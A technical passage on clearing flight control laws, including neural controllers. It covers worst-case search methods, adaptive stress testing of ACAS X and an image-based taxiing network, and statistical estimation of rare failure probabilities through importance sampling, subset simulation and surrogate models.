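With two variables, the grid took much less computation and missed little. With seven, simulated annealing used less than a fifth of the grid's runs and found an angle of attack 3 degrees higher, at a Mach number and altitude between the grid points. Forssell and Hydén did not run the grid for sixteen variables. Combining the extremes of the fourteen model errors with the same 30 flight conditions would have taken 491,520 runs, or about 114 days. They did not test random sampling either, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from directing the search.

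Increasing the number of variables from seven to sixteen caused the largest rise in the worst angle, almost 5 degrees, mainly because the new variables included an error in the Mach number sensor. A better optimiser could not have found this increase in the seven-variable problem, which left that error out.

COFCLUO, the later European project that involved Airbus, distinguished two kinds of method, according to the European Commission's transport research database TRIMIS. One kind solves a simplified model in a form with no local optima, and a positive answer is then certain for that model. The other searches the full nonlinear equations, as Forssell and Hydén did, and can miss the worst case by getting stuck in a local optimum. These optimisers also have settings that ordinary engineers may find hard to understand. Airbus planned to use some of the methods in development first and propose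 them to the authorities once it trusted them.

Hybrid optimisers combine a broad search with a precise one so that they are less likely to get stuck in local optima. In *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System*, Weiser used one to clear a conventional control law for a solar-powered aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, which has a 27-metre wingspan and weighs 136 kg. The optimiser combined a genetic algorithm with a pattern search, which tries small steps around a good candidate. After a grid of tests, it varied eleven quantities: altitude, airspeed, the length and direction of a gust, the centre of gravity and six aerodynamic coefficients.

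The search found cases that broke three of the six limits. The load factor reached 2.39 against a limit of 2, and the aircraft also breached the overspeed and stall margins. In most of these worst cases, the coefficients lay inside their ranges rather than at the ends. Weiser then flew 3,000 random gust encounters with the nominal coefficients, and none broke the overspeed or stall limit, so random tests alone would have missed both problems.

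He also flew 3,000 random encounters with each of the three worst sets of coefficients, and none exceeded the values the search had found. This is a useful check on the search over gusts and flight conditions, but it could not reveal a worse set of coefficients because the coefficients stayed fixed in each batch.

#### Pilot inputs and gusts over time

A search can also vary what the pilot does. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite searched over pilot inputs and uncertain aircraft parameters together in *Computation of worst-case pilot inputs for clearance of flight control laws*, and found that leaving out the uncertainty changed the results considerably.

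For a linear system, theory narrows the search. The angle of attack at a given moment is then a weighted sum of the earlier inputs,

$$\alpha(t^*) = \alpha_0(t^*) + \sum_k h_k w_k ,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the angle without any input. The sum is largest if each input $w_k$ is at its upper limit where $h_k$ is positive and at its lower limit where $h_k$ is negative. Diepolder, Gabrys and colleagues (2016), in *Flight control law clearance using worst-case inputs*, found this pattern of full deflections in a simulated twin-engine aeroplane, with intermediate stick positions when the elevator reached its limit. The worst use of the pedals was to push them alternately at the frequency of the Dutch roll, a natural oscillation in which the aircraft yaws and rolls.

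A learned controller is nonlinear, so its worst input may be a moderate one. Full deflections are a good place to start a search, but testing only those is not enough.

Some controllers keep learning in flight, such as the neural networks NASA flew on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. Such a controller's response to a gust depends on the flight before the gust, because that flight changed its weights. A search for failures would therefore have to vary the earlier flight as well as the present state, and the record of each failure would have to include both. Freezing the weights removes the need to account for these changes.

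### Falsification: minimising the margin

Falsification applies the same idea to any requirement that has a margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the problem as

$$\min_{x_0,\,w}\; \rho\big(\varphi, \mathcal{M}(x_0, w)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the simulator, $x_0$ the starting state, $w$ the input over time and $\rho$ the margin for requirement $\varphi$. As soon as a run has a negative margin, the search has found a failure case and can stop.

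An optimiser needs each test input described by a short list of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. They reduce each test to ten numbers by choosing seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and interpolating between them. For the commuter aeroplane, 16 wind values two seconds apart could replace the 1,500 separate ones. The search would then miss a failure that requires a gust shorter than two seconds.

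The margin depends on these numbers in an irregular way, because taking minimums and maximums creates kinks. Optimisers deal with this differently.

*Evolutionary optimisers* work like the genetic algorithm above, with the margin as the score. They use only the ranking of the flights and can run a whole generation in parallel, but they usually need hundreds or thousands of flights.

*Bayesian optimisers* fit a statistical model to the flights so far. For each untested candidate $x$, the model gives a predicted margin $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and a common rule is to test next the candidate that minimises

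$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

The search is weighted toward cases with a low prediction or a high uncertainty, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two. This method makes good use of each flight, but fitting the model becomes slow after a few thousand flights, and the predictions become poor with more than about twenty variables.

*Gradient-based optimisers* calculate which small change lowers the margin fastest. Let $F$ be one step of the closed loop, controller included, so that $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, w_t)$. If the angle of attack peaks at step $t^*$, the effect of an earlier wind value $w_s$ on the margin is

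$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial w_s} = -\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial x_{t^*}}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t^*-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{s+1}}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_s}.$$

A program can compute the derivative with respect to all 1,500 wind values in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few simulations. This requires a simulator that software can differentiate, such as the JAX version of the F-16 model. Many industrial simulators are compiled programs that do not allow this. While the elevator is at its stop, a small change in the controller's output has no effect, so for those steps the derivative reflects how the wind moves the aircraft but not how the controller responds.

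### One search on the commuter aeroplane

Suppose the commuter aeroplane, flying at 70 m/s at full mass, needs an angle of attack of 6.5 degrees to hold its height. If it starts at 0 degrees, the learned controller raises the nose, overshoots and reaches 9.3 degrees after 1.5 seconds. An upward gust of 8 m/s at that moment adds another 6.5 degrees, bringing the angle to 15.8 degrees, which is above the 15-degree limit. The aeroplane and these numbers are invented, and the applicant does not know the numbers. A hybrid search over the eight variables might go as follows.

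1. The program flies 200 random cases. The smallest margin is 3.1 degrees.
2. It keeps the 20 cases with the smallest margins and breeds four generations of 100 flights each. The smallest margin falls to 0.6. Nearly all the survivors are slow and heavy, start at about 8 degrees with the nose rising, and meet the gust in the first half second.
3. From the best survivor, it changes one variable at a time by a small step, keeps any change that lowers the margin, and halves the steps when nothing helps. After 100 more flights, the margin is 0.1 and no longer falls.

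The program has used 700 flights and found no failure. It has reached a local minimum that an engineer would find convincing, because an aeroplane that starts close to the limit with its nose rising ought to be the worst case. The applicant runs the search again with new random cases and rejects any that resemble the first minimum. The second run finds a failure, with a margin of −0.8, when the aeroplane starts at 0 degrees and a gust hits at 1.5 seconds.

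The two runs took 1,400 flights, or 140 seconds of computing. Suppose this failure occurs only if the airspeed is below 72 m/s, the gust is stronger than 7.5 m/s, the initial angle is below 1 degree and the gust arrives within 0.3 seconds of the worst moment. Then at most one random flight in 160,000 meets all four conditions, and 1,400 random flights have less than a 1% chance of finding the failure. The grid of 100 million flights in the previous section would also miss it, because the grid's first two gust onsets, at 0 and 2.8 seconds, are both more than 0.3 seconds from the worst moment.

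### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification looks for the smallest margin, however unlikely the conditions that cause it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which a program controls the disturbances and earns a reward for making the aircraft fail. In the notation used here, the reward at each step is

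$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(w_t \mid x_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure, and $p(w_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest total. The penalty $d$ guides the search towards failure before it has found any. If the penalty is too small, the program does best by choosing the most ordinary weather and never making the aircraft fail.

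Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, therefore add a large fixed penalty for every run that ends without failure.

Suppose the vertical wind on the commuter aeroplane takes a new value each second from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Apart from a constant, a wind of $w$ contributes $-w^2/8$ to the reward. One gust of 8 m/s followed by calm air lowers the reward by 8, while two consecutive gusts of 4 m/s lower it by 2 each, or 4 in total. If both sequences push the aeroplane past the 15-degree limit, the search should return the two 4 m/s gusts, because that sequence is $e^4$, or about 55, times more likely.

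#### The tree search

Lee and colleagues find such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. Each simulated run has four stages.

1. The program starts at the initial state and follows the tree. At each state, it either adds a new disturbance or repeats an earlier one, choosing the one with the highest value of
$$Q(x,w) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(x)}{N(x,w)}} .$$
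Here $Q$ is the average total reward after that disturbance, $N(x)$ the number of visits to the state and $N(x,w)$ the number of times the program has tried the disturbance there. The second term favours disturbances that it has tried rarely.
2. When the run reaches a state that is not in the tree, the program adds it.
3. From there, it draws random disturbances until the run ends.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

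Wind can take infinitely many values, so the program could draw a new disturbance on every visit to a state and never try one twice. To prevent this, it allows at most about $0.5\,N(x)^{0.85}$ different disturbances at a state $x$ it has visited $N(x)$ times, which is 25 after 100 visits.

The program does not need access to the simulator's state. It sets the seeds of the random number generator, and because the same seeds always produce the same run, it can return to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there. Lee and colleagues needed this method because the FAA gave them the collision-avoidance software only in compiled form.

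### Near-collisions with ACAS X and TCAS

That software was a development version of ACAS Xa, which belongs to the same family as ACAS Xu but advises airline pilots to climb or descend. It uses no neural network. Lee and colleagues drew 100 encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic and simulated each one 2,000 times, for up to 50 seconds per run. The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots make on their own initiative. The simulated pilots obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The aircraft had a near mid-air collision if they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

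The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one of them, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. The pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft, and the reversal of the advisory came too late. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most useful one revealed a design flaw. Because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, all three can receive conflicting messages and end up with the same advisory, so they don't separate vertically. This encounter had a probability density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ given its starting state. Another, in which one aircraft was caught between two others, had a density of $10^{-16}$. These likelihoods helped distinguish the coordination problem, which was worth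 fixing, from the second problem, which may have no solution. The development team already knew about the coordination problem and was working on it.

Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They ran both in parallel with the same seeds and rewarded the program for a near-collision in one and a safe outcome in the other. For each direction of the comparison, they simulated 2,700 encounters 3,000 times each and kept the ten best runs per encounter.

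| System that fails while the other succeeds | Near-collisions in 27,000 runs kept | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

They consider the larger number for TCAS consistent with earlier random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer. The second column is the better measure because ten runs from one encounter can be nearly identical. Neither column gives a probability of collision. They cite separate simulations of up to 75 million encounters for that probability, which ACAS X reduced by 17% to 54%. They report no random search for cases in which only one of the two systems fails. Such a search would presumably have done even worse than the random search that tested ACAS X by itself.

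### A flight-management system and a taxiing network

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested conventional software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. The search chose up to 12 waypoints and the winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Each search method had 5,000 runs.

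| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes from the navigation database | 0 | – |
| Random waypoints and winds | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method, which refits the sampling distribution to the best runs | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The last row overstates the tree search's success because many of the failures differ only slightly. Once the search finds a failure, it keeps returning to look for more likely versions of it. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which random sampling can also produce. The search also found a new kind of failure, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one case they were about 486 feet apart, and the computed path overshot the end of the turn by three nautical miles.

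The taxiing experiment comes closer to a learned flight controller. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a network to steer a simulated Cessna along a taxiway from camera images reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 random simulations with different clouds and starting positions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

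They then allowed each pixel to change by up to a fixed amount once a second. Searching over 128 pixels at every step would be infeasible, so they used Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, to compute the disturbance that turns the aircraft most strongly to one side. The tree search chose only the side and strength. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline.

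With pixel changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found one after 26 steps. At 3.5%, it made the aircraft leave the taxiway by steering it first one way and then the other, whereas pushing it constantly to one side was not enough. Julian and colleagues also replaced Marabou with random sampling, trying 5,000 random disturbances at each step and using the most effective one, which took roughly the same computing time. With this method, the aircraft never went beyond 5 metres at 3.5%.

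The network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, which gave engineers an explanation of the result that they could use. When the team replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge.

### The F-16 benchmark and newer search tools

Random search is more competitive on the shared F-16 problem. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models (2023)* and *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems (2024)* train a model to generate inputs with low margins. Both leave out problems on which random search found a failure within 75 simulations in more than half of 50 repetitions. Both keep the F-16 problem, so random search found a crash at most about half the time. This suggests that less than about 1% of the sampled starting states lead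 to a crash, though such crashes are still far more common than the near-collisions of ACAS X. Leaving out the problems that random search solves easily also makes directed search look better overall.

Different tools succeed on different problems. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (2025)* reports a comparison based on the 2024 ARCH-COMP competition. The tool FReaK needed very few simulations on most problems but could not find a crash of the F-16, while a method based on decision trees found one.

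A fair comparison of simulation counts has to include any simulations used in training. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems (2020)* reports that the best tool in the 2019 competition needed only one simulation on some problems, but that was after training.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model as the optimiser. The model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the results so far and the signal values when the margin was smallest, and proposes one new test at a time. They tried it on the problems from the 2025 competition, whose results appear in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements. On six, it typically found a failure with its first test.

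A numerical optimiser has no information before its first test, whereas a language model can infer from the word "throttle" that full throttle makes a car go fast. This should help it find failures with an obvious physical cause, such as a heavy aeroplane in a strong gust. It will probably help less with a failure caused by an odd response in one small region of a network, because no variable's name indicates where that region is.

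Developers of learned flight controllers have been slower to adopt directed search. Marquis and Farhood tested their 2026 controllers on two sets of 1,000 simulated flights. In the first set, one of three control surfaces jams at a random time in one of nine positions. In the second, a surface flutters for one to ten seconds, a fault that the controllers had not met in training. Each of the 27 possible jams occurs about 37 times in the first set, which covers the jams themselves reasonably well but gives thin coverage of jams combined with particular winds and moments of a manoeuvre. The F-16 throttle network from the same year had only 20 test flights in each condition. Both studies measure typical performance well, but neither concentrates its tests on the cases most likely to fail.

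### Choosing a method

The cost of one simulation usually narrows the choice first.

| Method | Cost per simulation it suits | Variables | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Low | Any number, if failures are common | Not needed |
| Evolutionary search or annealing | Up to about a minute | Tens | Not needed |
| Bayesian optimisation | Minutes to hours | Up to about twenty | Not needed |
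| Gradient-based search | Low to moderate | Thousands | Needed |
| Adaptive stress testing | Low | Long sequences of disturbances | Not needed, but it needs a probability for each disturbance |

These limits are rules of thumb. For the commuter aeroplane, where a simulated flight takes 0.1 seconds and the search has eight variables, an evolutionary search with many restarts is sensible. If the simulator took an hour per flight because it modelled the airflow in detail, the applicant could run perhaps a few hundred flights and would do better with Bayesian optimisation. If the wind could change every fiftieth of a second and the simulator were differentiable, gradients would be the only practical way to adjust all 1,500 values.

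An applicant with several requirements can search for the worst cases of all of them at once. *Application of Optimization-based Worst Case Analysis to Control Law Assessment in Aerospace* (Joos, 2015) points out that this reduces the number of simulations, since one simulated flight can provide a margin for every requirement.

Random sampling is worth including in any plan. It is easy to check, and it shows whether the directed search was worth the effort. Its results can also be used to estimate the probability of failure, whereas those of a directed search must be corrected first.

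### How a search misleads

A search can find the same failure many times, as it did with the 4,394 failures of the trajectory predictor. The number of failure cases therefore depends mostly on how long the search continued after finding the first one. An applicant can group the cases by cause, or restart the search away from those already found, as in the second run on the commuter aeroplane.

Unlikely disturbances are harder to deal with because the search is only as realistic as the probabilities it uses. Some of the near-collisions involving ACAS X occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it, or climbed suddenly towards another aircraft while passing it. Lee and colleagues think the sudden climbs are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive a traffic alert beforehand and the simulator ignored its effect.

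In the taxiing experiment, the probability depended only on the size of the largest pixel change. A pattern designed to mislead the network therefore received the same probability as any other disturbance of that size. If such a pattern pushes all 128 pixels in particular directions, independent random noise would match those directions in about one of every $2^{128}$, or $3 \times 10^{38}$, images. The failure still exposed a real weakness between the dashes, but its assigned probability is almost no guide to how often it would occur on a real taxiway.

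A search works poorly when the margin stays the same as flights get closer to failure. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* drops one competition problem because the problem's margin takes only a few values. The commuter aeroplane would have the same difficulty if its requirement were that the stall warning stay silent, with a margin of 1 for silence and −1 for a warning. A flight whose angle of attack peaks at 14.9 degrees would then score the same as one that peaks at 5, and even a good optimiser would do little better than random sampling. Basing the margin on the angle of attack avoids this. A miss distance that varies can still be a poor guide if it is noisy. In the trajectory experiment, the tree search performed much like random sampling for about 500 runs, which Moss and colleagues attribute to a noisy miss distance.

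The most serious mistake is to conclude too much from a search that finds no failure. Joos (2009), in *Flight control law clearance using optimization-based worst-case search*, considers it harder to rule out a weakness with confidence than to find one, because ruling it out requires finding the global optimum. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, and could not tell whether none was possible from those starting states or the search had missed one. An applicant who had used only FReaK on the F-16 would have reported no crash.

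A search can find a failure without finding the most likely one. Julian and colleagues repeated their search with the same 3.5% limit but let the program choose from six disturbance strengths instead of two. The six included the original two, so the earlier 21-step failure was still available. The program instead returned a 46-step failure that was about $10^{44}$ times less likely under the same probability model. The search did worse with more strengths to choose from, and this was clear only from comparing it with the simpler search.

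## From failures found to a probability of failure

The search on the commuter aeroplane found a failure in slow flight with a strong, well-timed gust. To compare the controller with a target such as one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, a regulator also needs to know how often this failure happens. If every variable were spread evenly over its range, at most one flight in 160,000 would meet the conditions for it. But an even spread means that one flight in 16 meets a gust stronger than 7.5 m/s. If the true proportion is one in 10,000, the limit falls to one flight in 100 million.

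A longer list of failures would not help either. Adaptive stress testing gives a likelihood for each failure it finds, but the regulator needs the total probability of all failing flights, including those the search missed.

### Flights without a failure

The simplest way to estimate that total is to draw starting states and gusts at random, in the proportions expected in service, and count the failures. Suppose the applicant flies $n$ independent flights this way and sees none. If each flight fails with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

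$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent test flights produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per flight, $p$, is about $3/n$, because any larger $p$ would have given the applicant a better than 95% chance of seeing a failure. A thousand flights without a failure therefore support a limit of 0.003, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion such flights. A single failure among the $n$ flights raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

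The regulator sets its target per flight hour, and each of the commuter aeroplane's simulated flights lasts 30 seconds, or 120 to the hour. The applicant would therefore need about 360 billion simulated flights without a failure.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no test could establish such figures for software. It makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software, even though software does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Its inputs arrive at random, so its wrong outputs do too. The standard way to measure a failure rate is life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system under actual operating conditions and record when they fail.

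Suppose the system is allowed to fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about $10^{10}$ hours, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing one copy is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to the failure probability of one program, which had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six bugs. By that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

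The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two of three will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, so independence can't be assumed. A test of feasible length can't confirm it either, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Separately trained networks may also fail together if they learned from the same examples, because they share any gaps in those examples.

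Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Standards do not yet fully reflect this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the highest safety level, while another part recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

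### What simulation changes

Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time. They give the expected test time as $RKt/P$, where $R$ is the time needed to test one input, $K$ the number of inputs per unit of time in service, $t$ the mission length and $P$ the allowed probability of failure. A system that receives one input a month and can process it in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. But a flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, and they expected real-time software to use its computer's full capacity, which would keep tests from running much faster than real time.

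That expectation does not hold for a small network on modern hardware. The commuter aeroplane's simulator covers 30 seconds of flight in 0.1 seconds, so a thousand processors together run 300,000 times faster than real time. They could simulate the 1.14 million years of flight in under four years, and the 360 billion clean flights in about 14 months. This is expensive but possible, at least with a simulator this fast.

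But the result would describe the simulator, whereas life testing uses the actual system in actual conditions. Every simulated flight would share the simulator's errors, however many the applicant runs.

### Importance sampling

The applicant can reduce the number of flights by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. This is importance sampling. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a flight, $p(x)$ for its probability density in service, and $F(x)$ for a function that is 1 if the flight fails and 0 otherwise. For any other density $q$ that is positive wherever failures can occur,

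$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where the program now draws the $x_i$ from $q$. A flight that is a thousand times more common in the test than in service counts for a thousandth of a failure. Failure cases from a directed search are useful here because they indicate where to place $q$.

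In the simplest example, a single gust has a standard normal distribution and the aeroplane fails whenever the gust exceeds 5. The exact probability of failure, $P_{\text{fail}}$, is about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. With $n$ runs of plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{nP_{\text{fail}}}$, so reducing the error to 10% takes $100/P_{\text{fail}}$, or about 350 million, runs.

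Now draw the gusts from a normal distribution centred on 5. About half of them cause a failure, and each failure gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = e^{12.5 - 5x}.$$

A gust of exactly 5 counts as $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ of a failure, and stronger gusts count for less. The error depends on the average squared weight of the failures, which is $e^{25}$ times the probability that a standard normal value exceeds 10. This product is $5.5 \times 10^{-13}$, or $6.7\,P_{\text{fail}}^2$. The variance of a single run is therefore $5.7\,P_{\text{fail}}^2$, and a relative error of 10% takes $5.7/0.1^2$, or about 570, runs. This reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 600,000.

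### A second failure region

Suppose the aeroplane also fails in downdraughts stronger than 5, that is, in gusts below −5. The true probability doubles to $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The applicant does not know about the second region and runs the same 570 gusts centred on 5. None of them comes near −5, so the estimate is again about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true value, and the calculated error is again about 10%.

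The formula is still correct on average, but that average includes gusts below −5, which this $q$ produces about once in $10^{23}$ runs and which then receive a weight of $10^{16}$ or more. In practice no such gust is sampled, and the calculated error is small because it reflects only the gusts that were. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) likewise points out that an estimate made with a sampling density learned from data is only as good as the density's coverage of the failures, and that somebody has to certify that coverage.

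A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the mixture $q = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)p$, where $s$ concentrates on the suspected failures. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which allows them to derive an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\beta$ even if $s$ has missed a region:

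$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least $8.6/n$. A guaranteed limit of one in a billion would therefore take more than 8.6 billion runs, whereas plain sampling would take three billion runs without a failure.

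Only the runs from the ordinary distribution test a region that $s$ misses, and the $3/n$ limit applies to those runs. Importance sampling can estimate a tiny probability with a few hundred runs if the applicant has found every important failure region. The applicant needs a separate argument that no important region is missing, and sampling cannot provide it without many more runs.

### Finding where to sample

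In the gust example, we knew that failures start at 5. For a controller with many variables, the program has to find the failures while it estimates their probability. Three families of methods do this.

#### Subset simulation

Subset simulation writes a rare event as a chain of more common ones. Shi and Holzapfel (2020), in *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation*, apply it to a conventional flight controller, since limits for automatic landing can be as low as $10^{-9}$. If $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_m$ are ever smaller sets of flights and the last contains only the failures, then

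$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

For the gust that fails the aeroplane above 5, it works like this:

1. The program draws 1,000 gusts from the ordinary distribution. The strongest 100 exceed about 1.28, so the probability of exceeding 1.28 is about 0.1.
2. From those 100, it generates 900 more by making small random changes. It rejects any change that takes a gust below 1.28, and accepts the others in such a way that the gusts keep their ordinary proportions.
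3. The strongest 100 of these 1,000 exceed about 2.33. The program repeats the procedure from there, and the threshold rises to 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.
4. Of the 1,000 gusts above 4.75, about 287 exceed 5. The estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.287 = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

This takes $1{,}000 + 6 \times 900 = 6{,}400$ runs. The relative error is at least 24%, and somewhat larger in practice because neighbouring gusts resemble each other. The estimator is also biased, though *A risk analysis framework for real-time control systems* (2021) describes the bias as small. For a flight controller, the margin replaces the gust strength, and the program keeps the flights with the smallest margins.

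The commuter aeroplane shows how this can go wrong. Most flights with small margins started near 8 degrees, while the failure started at 0 degrees and needed a gust at the right moment. If none of the first 1,000 flights is close to that failure, the program discards the region around it at the first threshold and never returns to it.

#### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling density $q_\theta$ until it resembles the distribution of failures. After each batch, it chooses the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

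$$\sum_i F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\log q_\theta(x_i),$$

where $q$ is the density that produced the batch. Early batches contain no failures, so the program treats the worst tenth of the runs as if they had failed. In the gust example, the strongest tenth of the first batch averages 1.75, so the next batch is centred there. After a few batches, the centre settles near 5.2, the average strength of a gust above 5.

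A density with one peak cannot match failures in two separate regions, and even one with several peaks may miss some. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a two-variable problem with three failure regions. A mixture with light tails, which rarely produces distant samples, missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper proposes using a density with heavier tails.

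Long sequences of disturbances are harder still. If the wind changes 1,500 times in a flight and $q$ shifts each value by a tenth of a standard deviation, the variance of the weights is about $e^{15}$, or three million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore trains a network to choose the next disturbance's distribution from the current state. On a pendulum that a simple controller keeps upright, the network learned to push it further in whichever direction it was already leaning. Its samples included falls to both sides, while 200 plain samples included none.

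#### Surrogate models

If each simulation is slow, the program can fit a surrogate, a fast approximation that predicts the outcome. Shi and Holzapfel fit polynomials to the margin and run the simulator only on the most promising samples at each threshold. If they simulate a fifth of 1,000 samples, each threshold requires 200 simulations instead of 900.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes using the surrogate only to decide where to sample, then calculating the estimate from true simulations. A poor surrogate then wastes runs or misses a failure region, but every failure counted in the estimate occurred in the simulator. The program can instead calculate the estimate from the surrogate's predictions, which takes less computation but introduces the surrogate's errors into the estimate.

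### Results for learned controllers and other systems

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to apply these ideas to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One controller kept a simulated humanoid standing, and another drove a simulated racing car. The final humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs, which was too rare to learn from. Earlier versions from the same training had fallen far more often, so the team trained a network on those falls to predict the probability of failure $f(x)$ from the starting state $x$. They then sampled starting states in proportion to $\sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x)$.

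This method estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, after 15,000 runs, where plain sampling needed 510,000. For the car, it took 750 runs instead of 11,000. The method depends on the final controller failing in much the same states as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues warn that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure in some states.

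The team did not try subset simulation or the cross-entropy method because both methods need to rank the passing runs by how close they came to failing, and the team's simulator reported only whether a run had failed.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a network that finds the runway in camera images. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, generated each image in a flight simulator and counted a missed runway as a failure. Their surrogate predicts the probability of failure at every point. In each round, the program tests three new points: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. Finally, it adds up the surrogate's predictions over a grid of 500 by 500 points,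 weighting each by how often that point occurs in service.

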